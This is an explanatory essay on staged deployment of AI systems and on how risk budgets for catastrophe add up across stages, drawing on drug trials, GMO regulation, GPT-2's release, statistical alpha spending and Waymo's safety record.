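# Staged deployment of AI in which each stage must justify the risk of the next

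## What staged deployment is and what it promises

Staged deployment means training, testing or releasing a technology in limited steps, and using the results of each step to decide whether to take the next. Drug makers and plant breeders worked this way for decades before developers of artificial intelligence (AI) did. The approach appeals most where an accident could be very large, because a small early step gives developers a chance to find a danger before exposing everyone to it.

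Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in the usual stages in autumn 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu 2026) announced it on 28 October as Google's strongest model, with particular ability in cybersecurity. At first only a selected group of cyber defenders could use it. Google planned to extend access through its Fairwind programme, which required a background check, restricted access to internal security teams, and logging of use (Cornelißen 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). On 10 November, Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

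### Stages, gates and budgets

A *stage* is a limited step in the training, testing or release of a system, with a set scale and set users, such as Carbon's two weeks with the defenders. A *gate* is the decision, made by a stated rule, on whether the next stage may begin. A developer who widens access because nothing bad has happened and customers are waiting has not used a gate, because no rule established beforehand which findings would stop the release.

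*Catastrophe* here means harm so large and lasting that nobody can repair it, such as mass deaths from an AI-assisted attack or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A *warning* is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows that a system is more dangerous than people thought. Staged deployment depends heavily on warnings coming before catastrophe, because without them the small stages give nobody a reason to stop.

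The *risk budget* is the largest probability of catastrophe that a stage, or the whole programme, may carry. The *safety margin* is the gap developers leave between their estimate of a stage's risk and the limit they have set for it, in case the estimate is too low. If the limit is 0.3% and the estimate is 0.1%, the true risk could be up to three times the estimate without exceeding the limit.

### Two ways to fund the next stage

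One stage can help justify the next by giving the developer evidence that lowers the estimate of the next stage's risk. The system itself may not have changed, but the developer knows more about it. American drug law relies on this kind of evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation*, the earliest human trials should yield enough information about how a drug behaves in the body to let researchers design sound trials in patients. If the evidence instead raises the estimate of risk, the next stage should not begin.

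A stage can also bring in money, computing power and labour, which the developer can use for safeguards that lower the risk itself, such as monitoring, security and safety research. Carbon's wider release is one source of such money. Keverenge gives prices starting at $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $10 per million output tokens, both due to double on 1 December. But revenue improves safety only if the developer spends it on safety, and the developer could instead spend it on training a larger model.

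A developer can use the pause between stages both to learn about risks and to spend money on reducing them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes it as time for investments that reduce risk, such as monitoring for malicious actors and research on potential harms. But a release can bring in plenty of money and teach the developer very little about the risks, or the reverse. Thousands of satisfied customers may pay for a large safety team while their ordinary use reveals nothing about a rare disaster. A small, careful trial may uncover a serious flaw and leave no money to fix it. So when a company says that its last release justifies the next one, it matters whether the company learned more about the risks or only earned revenue.

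### The same releases as a bounded-risk scheme and as a ratchet

A *bounded-risk scheme* is a staged scheme whose total probability of catastrophe, across all stages, stays below a limit set in advance. A *ratchet* is a process in which accepted risk rises from stage to stage and does not come back down. An outside observer may be unable to tell the two apart.

Suppose a developer plans to release a model to 200 security teams, then to 50,000 programmers, then to the public. Before any release, its analysts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% for the security teams, 1% for the programmers and 3% for the public. (All these numbers are invented.)

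In the bounded version, the developer sets a total risk limit of 1% and allows each of the three stages 0.3%, leaving 0.1% in reserve. The release to security teams, at an estimated 0.1%, is within its limit. The release to programmers is first estimated at 1%, so the developer waits until evidence from the security teams and new safeguards bring the estimate down to 0.2%. The developer holds back the public release in the same way until its estimate falls from 3% to 0.2%. The estimates for the three releases add up to 0.5%.

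The ratchet version has no limit on total risk. The release to security teams goes without incident. The estimated risk of releasing to programmers is still 1%, but managers accept it, citing the uneventful first stage and a rival's similar product. At the next gate, 3% seems a moderate increase over the 1% they have already accepted. The accepted risks add up to 4.1%, and 3% will be the starting point for debate over the developer's next system.

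| Stage | Estimate before any release | Bounded version: limit | Bounded version: estimate when the gate opens | Ratchet version: risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 security teams | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50,000 programmers | 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1% |
| The public | 3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 3% |
| Sum | 4.1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 4.1% |

Under either version, an observer would see the same three releases in the same order, and probably the same outcome. Even the ratchet gets through all three stages without catastrophe about 96% of the time (0.999 × 0.99 × 0.97 ≈ 0.96), so a clean record barely helps to tell which version the developer was running. An outsider would need to see the limits, when the developer set them, and the estimate at each gate. The estimates also have to be honest. If the true risk of the public release was 3% and the analysts persuaded themselves it was 0.2%, the scheme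 did not actually bound the risk.

### Where the idea comes from

Medicine has the most familiar version of staged deployment. The Code of Federal Regulations generally divides the testing of a new drug in people into three phases: the first has 20 to 80 subjects, the second usually no more than several hundred, and the third from several hundred to several thousand. The phases generally run in sequence but may overlap. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, pooled six decades of published figures and found that roughly 80 to 91% of the drugs that entered the first phase never reached the market. They attribute 77% of the failures to biological causes such as toxicity or lack of effect, and a fair number of the rest to commercial or undisclosed reasons. Several of them work for organisations that oppose animal testing, so their conclusions about animal studies should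 be read with care, but high failure rates are well known in the industry.

The plainest statement of the principle comes from biotechnology. Bergmans (2006), in *Basic framework for risk assessment for transgenic plants developed by the OECD*, traces it to a 1986 publication of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), known as the Blue Book. The Blue Book recommended moving genetically modified organisms from the laboratory to the greenhouse, then to limited field tests and finally to large ones. *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1990) put a "step by step" principle into European law, and *Directive 2001/18/EC* (European Union, 2001) kept it. Under recital 24 of the later directive (one of the numbered reasons that open an EU law), developers reduce containment and increase the scale of release gradually, and only when their evaluation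 of the earlier steps "indicates that the next step can be taken".

Both directives require a developer to submit a risk assessment to a public authority and get its consent before releasing anything. Under the Council of the European Communities' text, the developer also had to report the results of each release, and the authority could suspend or end a release if new information changed the assessment of the risks. Both laws explain near the top that this care is needed because living organisms reproduce and cross borders, and the effects may be irreversible.

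No outside authority oversaw the first well-known AI case. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version of it, for fear that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI moved to what it called a "staged release" only in May, a few months later. Over nine months it released four sizes of the model, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The company's report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), presents the intervals between releases as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

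OpenAI had a list of considerations at each stage. For the May release, it weighed how easily users could get coherent text from each size of GPT-2, how soon others would build the same thing, what misuse had been found and how much demand there was for good uses, among other things. It set no threshold for any of them. In August, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and that such results made it more cautious. It also thought a detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9 to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s. Findings from research partners, or malicious use of the August model, could still change the plan to release the full model.

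The findings were mixed. By November, OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone, and a partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. In a survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the previous size. The small difference made OpenAI "more inclined" to publish the full model, and it did.

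That decision was defensible for a model whose plausible misuses were spam and propaganda, especially as more than five groups had already replicated GPT-2 and larger models were public. But it would be a bad general rule for gates, because it judged risk against the stage just completed. A developer who always does that can add a lot of risk in small steps without ever reaching a limit. In 2023, AI companies began to set out their gates in scaling policies, which are published rules that tie further training or release to evaluations and safeguards.

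### The case for staging and the case against

Staging is meant to let people learn while the stakes are small. According to Bergmans, the Blue Book held that researchers who observe an organism closely at each stage can predict how it will behave in the next, less confined one. If the prediction is wrong, fewer people are exposed and it is easier to pull back. Staging also gives everyone else time to prepare. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI was trying to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

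Theory alone is a poor substitute for staged deployment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that organisations running groups of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, use tests that expose the organisation to possible harm by degrees. The reason it gives is that scientific understanding of how language models behave is too limited for any single method to establish whether a system is safe. If analysis in advance cannot show that a system is safe, the alternatives to staging are to release it to everyone at once or to withhold it. Neither produces much knowledge about its use in time to act on it.

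Staged deployment can also give false reassurance, a problem biotechnologists met early. In 1992 the OECD published "Good Developmental Principles", or GDP, for designing small field trials so that their risk would be negligible. Critics then pointed out what Bergmans calls the "trap of GDP". If experimenters set up a trial so that nothing can go wrong, and nothing does, they have learned only that they followed the rules. The many small trials of modified crops therefore could not prove the crops safe. Carbon's first stage is open to the same objection. The selected defenders are very unlikely to use the model to attack a hospital, so we would expect two weeks without incident whether or not the model is dangerous in other hands.

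Bergmans's remedy is to keep the small trial but look for hazards from the start, and to run the necessary experiments during the trial instead of leaving them until the scale-up. OECD experts also came to reject a fixed sequence of steps. They thought the analysis at each stage should determine how large the next step may be, so a developer might sometimes skip a step and sometimes have to take a smaller one than planned.

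Rare effects are harder to deal with because some occur too seldom for a small experiment to catch, and others appear only after years of growing a crop commercially. The OECD argued that breeders know their plants well enough to predict many such events and test for them beforehand. AI developers have far less experience with their systems, which they replace every few months. Scale can also create new failures. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe together, because they pass on and reinforce one another's errors. Even a long trial of a single agent would not reveal this problem.

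The choice of early users also matters. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a staged release might miss some uses of a model, and that auditors might fear losing access if they share unflattering results. It proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets in early. Such a board could broaden the evidence, but it would depend on the developer keeping the model within its current stage. Stability AI did not manage this in 2022, when it offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before the planned release of its weights (the trained parameters, with which anyone can run the model). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

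## Adding up risk across stages

A developer can keep the risk of every stage under a low limit and still run a high total risk, because small risks add up. Whether the total stays bounded depends on the number of stages and how fast the risk falls from one to the next.

### The summation bound

Let rₖ be the probability that catastrophe happens in stage k, given everything known when the stage starts. Stage k may start only if rₖ is no greater than a limit, bₖ. A *path* is one complete course the programme might take: which stages the developer runs, what each one shows, and where the developer stops. If the limits add up to no more than B on every path, the total probability of catastrophe is at most B.

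The proof starts from the fact that the first catastrophe can happen in only one stage. The total probability is therefore the sum of the probabilities that it happens in stage 1, in stage 2, and so on. The probability for stage k is the average of rₖ over all paths, counting rₖ as zero on paths where stage k never starts. So the total is the average, over all paths, of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. On each path that sum is at most b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + …, which is at most B, so the average is also at most B.

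This holds even if the stages are not independent, and the developer may change the limits along the way. For example, a developer who has a total risk limit of 1% and has allotted 0.3% to each of three stages can move part of the third stage's allowance to the second, provided the sum stays within 1% whatever happens next.

When the risks are fixed in advance, the exact total is 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…, which is slightly less than the sum. The table gives this total for three patterns of risk.

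| Risk at stage k | Total after 10 stages | After 50 | After 1,000 | With no end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every time | 9.6% | 39.5% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1%, halving each time | 1.98% | 1.99% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| 1% divided by k | 2.9% | 4.4% | 7.2% | 100% |

A constant 1% risk per stage compounds to 39.5% over 50 stages. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves at each stage, the sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … stays below 2%, however many stages there are.

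Even if each stage is less risky than the last, the sum of the risks can still grow without limit. Suppose stage k carries a risk of 1%/k, so that the risks run 1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, 0.25% and so on towards zero. Stages 3 and 4 together add more than 0.5%, as do stages 5 to 8 and every later block twice as long as the one before, so the sum never levels off. The growth is slow, and even a million stages would give an overall risk of only about 13%. If the first stage carries 10% instead, the same pattern gives 37% by stage 50. A developer who says only that each release is safer than the last has not stated a limit on the total risk.

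### What the sum has to include

Limits on risk per month add up in the same way as limits per stage. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed capping the existential risk that each leading company may run, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. Thirty months at that cap would allow a total risk of about 26%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) works through a scenario with a ceiling of a little under 5% a month and at most 30 months of development. Together, the ceiling and the deadline guarantee only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77.2%. Some of the policies that Gan simulates bring it down to 2 to 8% by staying well below the ceiling in most months, but the ceiling and the deadline don't require this. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative risk would limit the probability directly. The scenario's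 figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from data, but the point about how monthly risks add up does not depend on them.

Gan also separates the risk of training a stronger model from the risk of having a model in the world, which accumulates every month. A stage's risk can therefore continue after the next stage begins. If the programmers in the earlier example keep using the model after its public release, the developer must keep counting the risk from their use. Delay can also raise the total risk. One rule in Gan's scenario lengthens development from 18 months to 30, and if safety research makes no progress in that time, the probability of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

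The sum should also cover different kinds of harm. A model that passes separate gates for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control at 0.3% each could carry a total risk of up to 0.9%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks tend to judge risks one by one and often have no stated rule for combining them. Other industries have dealt with this problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which merged three separate limits into one total.

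Risk also adds up across developers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) points out that society accepts the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time. Five companies that each keep their risk to 1% may together expose everyone to a risk of nearly 5%.

### Errors that get past the gate

The bound assumes that each risk estimate rₖ is correct. If the true risk can be as much as c times the estimate, the total can be as much as cB. A developer with a limit of 1% and estimates three times too low may be taking a total risk of 3%.

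Dividing every limit by c would restore the bound, and a safety margin is meant to do roughly this. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires such a margin. Ziosi and colleagues say it should allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people bypass. They found that developers often leave the margin out. Choosing its size is hard because nobody knows c. Developers also can't count on errors cancelling out over many stages. If the same team uses the same test at every gate, and it misses two thirds of the risk, every estimate is too low by the same factor.

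The gate makes this worse by letting through the stages whose risk the analysts have underestimated. Suppose every candidate stage truly carries a 2% risk, and the analysts' estimates scatter around that figure, with about two thirds of them between 1% and 4%. If the limit is 1%, about 16% of the stages will pass, and the analysts will have underestimated the risk of each by at least half. If the scatter follows the usual bell curve (on a scale where halving and doubling are equal distances), the average estimate among the stages that pass is 0.72%. After ten such stages, the developer will calculate a total risk of 7.2%, while the true total is 18.3%. This can happen even if the analysts are unbiased, since their estimates are centred on the true risk before the gate selects among them.

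Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a developer can commission a new estimate each time its stage fails, four independent tries give an even chance that at least one comes in under 1%, and ten give an 82% chance. Some of the work between attempts may be real improvement, but if only the latest estimate counts, a pass could be due to either improvement or luck.

How much selection matters depends on the true risks of the stages that reach the gate. If most candidate stages truly carried a risk of 0.1%, most of those that passed would deserve to. Selection would also matter less if the analyst knew that stages of this type usually carry 2%. The analyst would then treat an estimate of 0.7% as low by chance, correct it back towards 2% and keep the gate closed. The words "given everything known" in the definition of rₖ require this correction. In practice, analysts of new AI systems have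 little idea what risk is typical, so they can hardly make it.

One remedy is to choose a system's settings using one set of data and check them using another. Sun, Wang and colleagues do this in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026), in a setting where errors do little harm. Three language models answer questions in turn. If the first model's confidence score is high enough, its answer stands; otherwise the question goes to the next model. Each question gets an accepted answer from at most one model, so the models' contributions to the error rate add up exactly, and the designers can divide one overall error limit among them. They prepare candidate settings on one set of questions, choose between them on a second, and check each model against its share of the limit on a separate third set. If any model fails the check, the system switches to a fallback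 chosen in advance.

A developer could copy this separation by having one team design the stage and its safeguards and another team test them with methods the first has never seen. But Sun and colleagues could count wrong answers, and they reported their comparisons at a budget of 45%. No one can check a 0.3% limit on the risk of catastrophe by counting how often catastrophes occur.

### Spending a budget and earning one

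Statisticians have two ways to track accumulated risk of this kind. The risk they track is that of a false discovery, such as concluding that a useless drug works. Researchers choose how large a chance of a false discovery they will accept in each test, called alpha. Without some overall control, a researcher who runs enough tests will almost certainly make a false discovery.

In 1983, the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced *alpha spending* for clinical trials in which researchers look at the data several times before the end. The researchers fix the total chance of a false discovery, say 5%, and a rule for how much of it they may use at each look. If they use 1% on the early looks, 4% is left for the rest of the trial. A bounded-risk scheme does the same with the total chance of catastrophe, dividing it across the stages of deployment.

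Foster and Stine (2008), in *α‐investing*, proposed a more generous system in which each discovery adds to the budget. *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013) gives the rules. The researcher starts with a pool of "wealth", and a test at level α that finds nothing reduces it by α/(1 − α). A test that makes a discovery instead increases the pool by up to the overall error rate the researcher has chosen. For example, with an overall rate of 5%, a starting pool of 0.05 and a first test at the 2% level, the pool falls to about 0.03 if the test finds nothing and rises to up to 0.10 if it makes a discovery. A researcher who makes many discoveries can therefore keep testing indefinitely, and *Cost-aware Generalized α-investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) describes a case in which the wealth grows without bound.

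In exchange, alpha investing gives a weaker guarantee. According to *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016), it limits the expected number of false discoveries only as a share of the expected number of all discoveries. With a 5% limit, a researcher who expects 1,000 discoveries can expect up to about 50 false ones, and a researcher who expects 10,000 can expect up to about 500. This is sensible in a field where other researchers can correct false results and true results keep their value.

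Restoring a risk budget after each safe stage makes no sense for catastrophe, since one catastrophe is enough to end the programme and no number of successful stages makes up for it. Suppose a developer starts with a risk budget of 1%, uses all of it on the first stage, and has the 1% restored when that stage ends safely. If this repeats, every stage stays within its numerical limit, but the total risk climbs to 39.5% after 50 stages, the same as if there had been no budget. If each safe stage restored double the risk it had used, the seventh stage could carry a risk of 64%.

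The developer promised to keep the risk of the whole programme under 1%, and that total included the first stage, which was still ahead. Now that the first stage has ended safely, its risk is zero, and the developer is right to treat it that way when deciding what to do next. But resetting the total to zero after each safe stage amounts to making a new promise each time.

Success can still help without changing the total. Evidence from a safe stage may lower the risk estimate for the next one, which then uses less of the budget. A developer who allotted 0.3% to a stage but, on a sound estimate, needed only 0.1% can carry the other 0.2% forward. A stage arguably also deserves credit if it reduces danger elsewhere, for instance by helping defenders close security holes. Risk managers sometimes accept a new risk if they have achieved an equal or greater reduction somewhere else, a principle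 that Ziosi and colleagues call "globally at least equivalent". To claim this credit, the developer would have to show how much catastrophic risk the stage had removed, which is much harder than showing that the stage went well.

### Proposals for numerical limits

Most scaling policies rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues contrast these with *risk thresholds*, which directly limit the risk itself. For example, a risk threshold might prohibit a system from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. The researchers consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the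 capability thresholds when making decisions.

Later proposals make more use of numbers. Caputo and colleagues propose sorting systems into tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm, with required safeguards for each tier. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. They add that numerical estimates would let managers draw up risk budgets across development and deployment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on severity and recommends graded scales, such as 0 to 10 deaths, 11 to 100 deaths and so on into the millions. The AI Futures Project's monthly cap is the closest to a working limit, but it limits a rate and does not limit the total. American aviation guidance also limits a rate, allowing about one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, so the expected number of accidents still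 grows with the number of flights.

Companies have mostly not followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance even partly in numbers. The industry's practical reason is that capability thresholds are currently easier to measure than quantitative risk, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). The Forum, an industry body, concedes that these thresholds can miss how people will use a system after release. A more basic problem is that they don't provide the risk estimates that the summation bound requires. A policy may require strong safeguards once a model can help a novice build a weapon, but the bound can't be calculated unless someone estimates whether the remaining risk is 0.01% or 1%.

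### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

The usual objection to numerical limits is that nobody can supply the numbers. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 and also held a public consultation. One consultation participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". The experts generally agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking, and that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. They rated a single threshold for unacceptable risk −0.67 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. This rating doesn't necessarily count against a total budget, since separate limits for separate harms still bound the total if they add up to at most B.

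Caputo and colleagues accept the objection for some risks and reject it for others. They argue that in cybersecurity, AI will probably cause small harms before large ones, because poorly defended systems will be breached before hardened ones. They also expect existing reporting schemes to record many of the attacks, so analysts can fit a model to the records. The possible outcomes of loss of control vary too widely for this. Where the error bars are unacceptably large, Caputo and colleagues would use carefully built scenarios instead of numbers. This approach is reasonable, but it makes the bound weakest for the harms where it matters most.

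*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts of advanced AI cannot even list the events to which they would assign probabilities. With a new drug, by contrast, doctors know what liver damage looks like and need only learn how often it occurs. The paper proposes a method borrowed from terrorism insurance. In 2024, a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb spreading 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium in central Atlanta, specified down to the street corner and the wind speed. Under the proposal, one group would write AI catastrophe scenarios in similar detail, and an independent group of underwriters would estimate their probabilities and losses. Repeating the process would add events that nobody had imagined before. The paper acknowledges that some events will always remain unimagined, so a total built this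 way is better read as a minimum than as a maximum.

The risk total can also include disagreement over a probability. Suppose three equally trusted analysts put a stage's risk at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%. The middle estimate is below a limit of 0.3%, but a developer who gives the three equal weight has to use their average, 0.37%, and cannot start the stage. Most of that average comes from the highest estimate. Uncertainty therefore uses up some of the risk budget, which gives the developer a reason to fund research that narrows it, but also a reason to choose less worried analysts.

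Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, and their warning applies to a figure like 0.37%. But the alternative is often a verbal label such as "low risk", which hides even more uncertainty. A developer who opens 50 gates because each stage is "low risk" has accepted a total risk of 0.5% if "low" means 0.01% per stage, and 39.5% if it means 1%.

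## How much a safe stage proves about the next

When a stage ends without catastrophe, the estimated risk of the next stage should fall, but usually only a little if such catastrophes are rare.

### The rule of three

By the rule of three, if a system has run n times without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system that fails with probability p on each run has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n runs safely, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 300 safe runs support an upper limit of about 1% on the failure rate, and 3,000 support a limit of about 0.1%.

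The developer in the earlier example allowed each stage a 0.3% chance of catastrophe. To support that figure from the record alone, the developer would need 1,000 safe stages of the same kind. Demonstrating the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take 3 billion safe hours, or more than 300 years of continuous flight by a thousand aircraft.

The best-known use of this reasoning concerns self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. The rule of three gives the same distance for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

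*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" here means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. The probability that the rate is below the limit also depends on what people knew beforehand, and it can be much lower than 95%. Suppose that 1 design in 100 never fails and the other 99 fail at a rate just above the limit. About five of the 99 will pass the test by luck, so a design that passes has only a 17% chance of being the one that never fails.

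Prior knowledge can also reduce the driving needed to show that a car is safe. Bishop and colleagues report that if analysts were already 90% confident that a car was a hundred times safer than the target of one death per 100 million miles, 69 million miles without a death would make them 95% confident that it met the target. That is a quarter of the distance otherwise needed, but few developers could justify such a strong belief before the driving starts.

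### The Waymo record

Waymo's driverless cars have covered almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. In September 2026, Waymo reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death.

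Waymo's record is strong evidence about injuries. In the figures up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers. Over the 220.6 million miles driven by then, that comes to about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 50, a gap too large to be plausibly explained by luck.

The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. In the spring, Waymo did not report deaths as a separate category because, it explained, its cars had not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At Kalra and Paddock's rate, average drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. Even a record with no deaths would therefore only just reach 95% confidence, and a single death would bring it below that level, whoever was at fault. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked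 him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. With only about three deaths expected, counting or excluding one such case can change the result.

An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, covered an earlier part of Waymo's record. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because, unlike Waymo, they don't volunteer their mileage. IIHS's president said that the federal data were not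 good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. A gate that relies on past safety needs data on both the number of failures and the amount of use.

### From past operation to future operation

Bishop and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by asking how much longer a system can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit, rather than trying to prove the stronger claim that its failure rate is below some tiny figure. That amount of future operation is the *confidence horizon*. Each safe period extends the horizon, which allows more operation, which may extend the horizon again, a process they call "confidence bootstrapping".

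The calculation starts with the probability P that the system has no dangerous fault and so would never cause an accident, however long it ran. Analysts must estimate P before operation begins, using design reviews, tests and simulations. With probability 1 − P, the system has a fault and will eventually cause an accident. The rate of accidents in that case is unknown, and the method does not require an estimate of it.

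Now suppose that the system has run safely for a while. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through that period without an accident. The chance of a clean record, whether the system is faulty or not, is P + (1 − P)x. If the next period is k times as long as the first, a faulty system gets through both with probability x^(1+k). Dividing the chance of getting through both periods by the chance of getting through the first gives the probability R of a safe future after a safe past:

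R = [P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Since the analysts don't know x, they use whichever value between 0 and 1 makes R smallest. The method is called *conservative Bayesian inference* because it updates beliefs on evidence, as any Bayesian method does, but fills every gap in those beliefs with the worst possibility. The analysts don't need to consider mixtures of several values of x. For any mixture, the average of x^(1+k) is at least as large as the average x raised to the same power, so a mixture never gives a smaller R than the single value at its average.

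For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the smallest R is 0.94, at x ≈ 0.69. Bishop and colleagues give the same 0.94. So if a system initially had a 90% chance of being free of dangerous faults and has run safely for a year, it has at least a 94% chance of running safely for five more years under the same conditions.

The value of x shows which fault most damages the prediction. A fault that strikes often would probably have shown up in the first period, and one that strikes extremely rarely will probably stay hidden in the next period too. The worst fault lies between these, with a 69% chance of staying hidden in the first period and then an 84% chance of striking during the next five. If the first period lasted 100,000 hours, this fault would strike about once every 270,000 hours.

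Bishop and colleagues also work backwards, from the confidence that a decision-maker wants to the prior probability P that it requires:

| Next period, as a multiple k of past safe operation | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
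| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

The bottom row is the most encouraging. Even someone who gives the system only a 7% chance of having no dangerous fault can be 95% confident that the next step will be safe, if that step is no larger than 4% of all the safe operation so far. In the top row, the next step is a hundred times as large as all the safe operation so far, and the safe record adds almost nothing to the confidence the analysts had at the start.

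### How fast the next stage can grow

Confidence horizons are measured in amounts of use, such as miles or vehicle-months. A growing fleet accumulates use faster, so it can reach the end of a horizon of many miles in a short time.

In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a developer of self-driving cars is 80% confident that they have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. The developer wants a 90% chance of no accident during a test programme. In the table, this corresponds to k = 3, meaning that a safe record supports three times as much further driving. One car drives safely for a month, which supports another three vehicle-months, enough to run three cars for the second month. If that month is also safe, the record is four vehicle-months and supports another 12, so the developer can run nine cars for the third month. If the fleet then stays at nine, its 13 vehicle-months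 of safe driving support another 39, or 4.3 months.

The example treats an accident rate of one per 100 million kilometres as if it were zero. If each car drives 10,000 kilometres a month, this is reasonable for about the first 100 vehicle-months, over which the ignored risk adds up to about 1%. After that, the developer needs a better calculation.

If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, their total use grows with the square of the time since production began. If a safe record supports k times as much further use, a record of t years therefore covers the next (√(1 + k) − 1) × t years. For k = 5, one safe year covers the next 1.45 years, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size. After five years of steady production, the record covers about the next 7.2 years. Opening a second identical factory at that point immediately cuts this to 5.8 years, and quadrupling production cuts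 it to 4.5, although three more safe years at the quadrupled rate would restore it to about 7.2.

A safe record covers a longer period ahead if the fleet grows in smaller steps. Bishop and colleagues describe five industrial vehicles that operate safely for two years before production starts at ten a month, again with k = 5. The record would have covered the next ten years if the fleet had stayed at five, but it covers only ten months once production starts. If the manufacturer instead builds three a month for the first year and then moves to ten, the record always covers at least about the next 15 months.

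AI products can grow much faster than car fleets. If use doubles at regular intervals, the horizon stops lengthening in calendar time. With k = 5, it stays at about 2.6 doublings, the time total use takes to reach six times its current level. If use doubled every six months, the horizon would be about 15 months, whether the product had been safe for one year or ten.

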